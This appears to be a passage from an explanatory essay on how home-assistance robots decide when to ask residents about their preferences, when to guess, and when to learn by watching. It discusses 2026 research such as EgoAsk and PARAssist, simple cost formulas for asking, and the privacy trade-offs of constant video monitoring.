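We can't tell how many such wants EgoAsk recovered, because Hu and colleagues did not measure whether what the robot learned was accurate or complete. The objects also belonged to the laboratory, and participants had to imagine they were at home. Some of their answers were presumably about their real belongings, but they must have made up others on the spot.

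EgoAsk chooses its questions with a simple formula:

value of a question = relevance to what the person is doing (0, 1 or 2) × usefulness for later help (0, 1 or 2)

If someone is drinking from a cup, asking what they usually drink from it scores 2 for relevance. It scores another 2 for usefulness if the answer would help the robot choose a cup later, for a total of 4. The system asks the highest-scoring question, or nothing if every score is zero.

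This keeps the conversation natural, but it directs the questions towards things people handle. A dead husband's coat that nobody touches has no connection with anything his widow is doing, so questions about it would score zero, however useful the answers. The robot would therefore tend not to ask about the things it can learn least about by watching.

### Offering a guess instead

A robot can make a question easier to answer by watching first and then suggesting something. Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, describe a robot that does this when it receives a vague request, such as "help me with the laundry". It compares the jobs a resident does herself with the jobs she gives the robot, and rates each for 15 demands, including reaching up, bending down and lifting. From these ratings it learns what kind of job she tends to hand over. It then lists things it could do and scores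 each one:

overall score = relevance to the situation × chance that she would want help with it

Moving the detergent might score 0.9 for relevance, but if she never asks for help with light objects, the second score might be 0.3, for a product of 0.27. Picking a sock up off the floor might score 0.6 and 0.8, for a product of 0.48, so the robot would suggest picking up the sock first.

Aliasghari and Nejat tested this on videos of three invented patterns, in which a person asked for help only with reaching up, only with bending down or only with heavy lifting. In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of the robot's top two suggestions matched the pattern and helped to get the washing machine started. But the robot took about a minute to make its suggestions. A faster setting took 20 to 24 seconds, still longer than most people would need to pick up the sock, and succeeded in 25 trials.

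The robot's suggestions haven't yet been tested on people who really wanted something. The method also treats a job that someone does alone as a job they don't want help with. But a woman may carry her own shopping upstairs because she doesn't like to bother anyone, or because she doesn't know the robot can climb stairs. The robot would then learn not to offer help, and she would go on carrying the shopping herself.

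### When is a question worth asking?

A robot shouldn't ask about everything. In the experiment, EgoAsk could ask at most three questions about each object. If a robot asked that many about each of 500 objects in a home, and each question took half a minute, the questions would take twelve and a half hours. Some people hire a cleaner partly to avoid giving instructions, and they are unlikely to be more patient with a robot.

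A simple rule is to ask when

p × c × n > q

Here p is the probability that the robot will make a mistake if it doesn't ask, c is the cost of one mistake, n is the number of times it expects to do the job, and q is the cost of the question. The rule assumes that one answer prevents the mistake from then on, and that without an answer the robot would keep repeating it.

We can compare these drawbacks by expressing each as the number of minutes a resident would give up to avoid it. The figures in this table are invented.

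| What the robot would do without asking | p | c | n | p × c × n | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the mug on the likeliest shelf | 40% | 0.25 | 300 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Move the medicine box to a cupboard | 2% | 2,000 | 1 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Take the dead husband's coat to a charity shop | 70% | 10,000 | 1 | 7,000 | 30 |
| Leave the coat on its hook | 30% | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 30 |

The robot should ask about the mug because it will put the mug away almost every day, so mistakes that each waste only a quarter of a minute of the resident's time would add up. It should also ask about the medicine box, even though it is almost sure where the box goes and will move it only once, because someone who can't find her tablets could come to serious harm.

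The coat shows that the rule must also specify what the robot would do if it didn't ask. Asking is clearly better than giving the coat away without asking. But the robot can also leave the coat where it is, and the worst likely result is that it hangs there for longer than the widow would like. Asking could upset her, which is why q is 30 minutes instead of half a minute. The robot should therefore leave the coat alone and say nothing. Some systems can already decline to move an object. A tactful human helper would probably also leave the coat and wait for her to mention it.

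The robot has to estimate p itself, so asking can recover only what it already suspects it might be missing. The owner of the bedside drawer keeps it without handles, but a robot might put the chance that somebody wants a drawer like that at 1%. If undoing the repair would take the owner 20 minutes, p × c × n is only 0.2, and the robot will fit new handles without asking. Its reasoning is sound, but its estimate is based on other people's drawers.

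An open question before the robot starts, such as "Is there anything here I might be tempted to fix?", would help with some of these cases. People leave a lot out when they answer open questions, as the surgeons did, so a walk round the house would probably work better than a chat in the kitchen.

### When one answer doesn't settle it

The resident may move her mugs when she buys a new kettle. She may also have meant that the mug goes on that shelf unless the shelf is full, or her partner may want it somewhere else. We can allow for this by asking when

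(p − e) × c × n > q

where e is the probability that the robot still gets it wrong after hearing the answer, and n now counts only the times before the answer goes out of date. If e is 10% for the mug and the answer lasts for 100 washes, the question saves 0.3 × 0.25 × 100, or 7.5 minutes. It is still well worth half a minute. For the medicine box, an answer may be good only until the next prescription, so the robot should ask every time or leave the box where it is.

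In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people watched a robot arm move in a way they didn't want and told it what to change. A spoken correction could fix the movement immediately, but new mistakes could appear when the surroundings changed at the next stage. After several corrections, the system had learned what the user wanted by the end of the sequence.

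The robot can also misunderstand an answer without anyone noticing. After each answer, EgoAsk confirmed that it had saved what the person said but didn't show what it had saved, and one participant complained about this. Hu and colleagues suggest that the robot repeat back what it has stored, including words like "usually", and check whether the answer applies only to today or to every day. This makes each question longer, but it should reduce misunderstandings.

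### Waiting for a correction

The resident only has to correct the robot when it guesses wrong. If she speaks up the first time her mug is on the wrong shelf, which takes her a quarter of a minute, guessing takes 0.4 × (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.2 minutes of her time on average. Answering a question takes 0.5 minutes, so the robot should guess.

If she mentions a mistake only one time in five, she will put up with five on average, including the one she finally mentions. The average time lost by guessing rises to 0.4 × (5 × 0.25 + 0.25), or 0.6 minutes. The robot should therefore ask, especially if she never complains.

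This strategy doesn't work for the medicine box, because the first mistake may harm her. It wouldn't work for the coat either, because the charity shop might have sold it by the time the widow objected.

A correction can also be hard to interpret. When someone pushes a robot's arm aside, they change its height, its route and its distance from everything in the room, and any of these might be what they cared about. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) have people move an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the correction. For example, if a robot is about to carry tea over a laptop, its owner could slide the laptop away instead of pushing the arm. Ngui and colleagues show that this reveals some preferences that corrections to the arm alone can't.

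The best evidence would come from residents correcting a robot that lives with them, and researchers are only starting to get close to this. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) tested a reminder robot in eight families' homes for about four days. The robot worked by itself, following a plan made for each family. But the researchers asked families what should change in an interview when they collected the robot, so the answers were feedback for the designers more than something the robot could learn from.

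*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a longer course of teaching, in which nurses, therapists, relatives and others who care for older people teach a pair of robot arms over up to three visits. One aim is to see how well the carers can predict what the robots will do. The lessons take place in a Georgia Tech research house. The teachers are carers rather than residents, so a carer could teach a robot to make soup well without knowing that her client dislikes it.

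### The price of being watched

Learning by watching requires almost no effort from a resident, but it can greatly reduce her privacy. In Aliasghari and Nejat's domestic tests, the robot analysed an image every 2.5 seconds. If it kept someone in view for 16 hours a day, it would analyse about 23,000 images a day, or 160,000 over the week of history it learns from. The design also allows the robot to transcribe the person's conversations with other people. A local computer handled most of the images in the tests, but the system sent a few from each activity to a model run by OpenAI.

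All this would help the robot learn that she doesn't like bending down, which she could have told it in five seconds. The images might also show her hospital letters, what she eats when she is alone, and a neighbour who came to talk about his divorce and never agreed to appear in them.

Asking isn't always more private than watching. EgoAsk uses video from the resident's glasses to choose its questions, so the resident gives up some privacy as well as time. One participant wanted the data to stay in the home and not go to the company's databases. A robot that asked questions after the chores, using only a list of the objects in the room, would need much less video, but people would have to rely more on memory. Questions can also be indiscreet. "Whose tablets are these?" is reasonable to ask a woman when she is alone, but not in front of her guests.

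The main advantage of asking is that the resident can decide what to say. If she tells the robot never to open a certain drawer, it can obey without finding out what is inside. She may be reluctant to bring this up herself, so it would be easier if the robot asked everyone, on its first day in each home, whether there was anything it shouldn't open.
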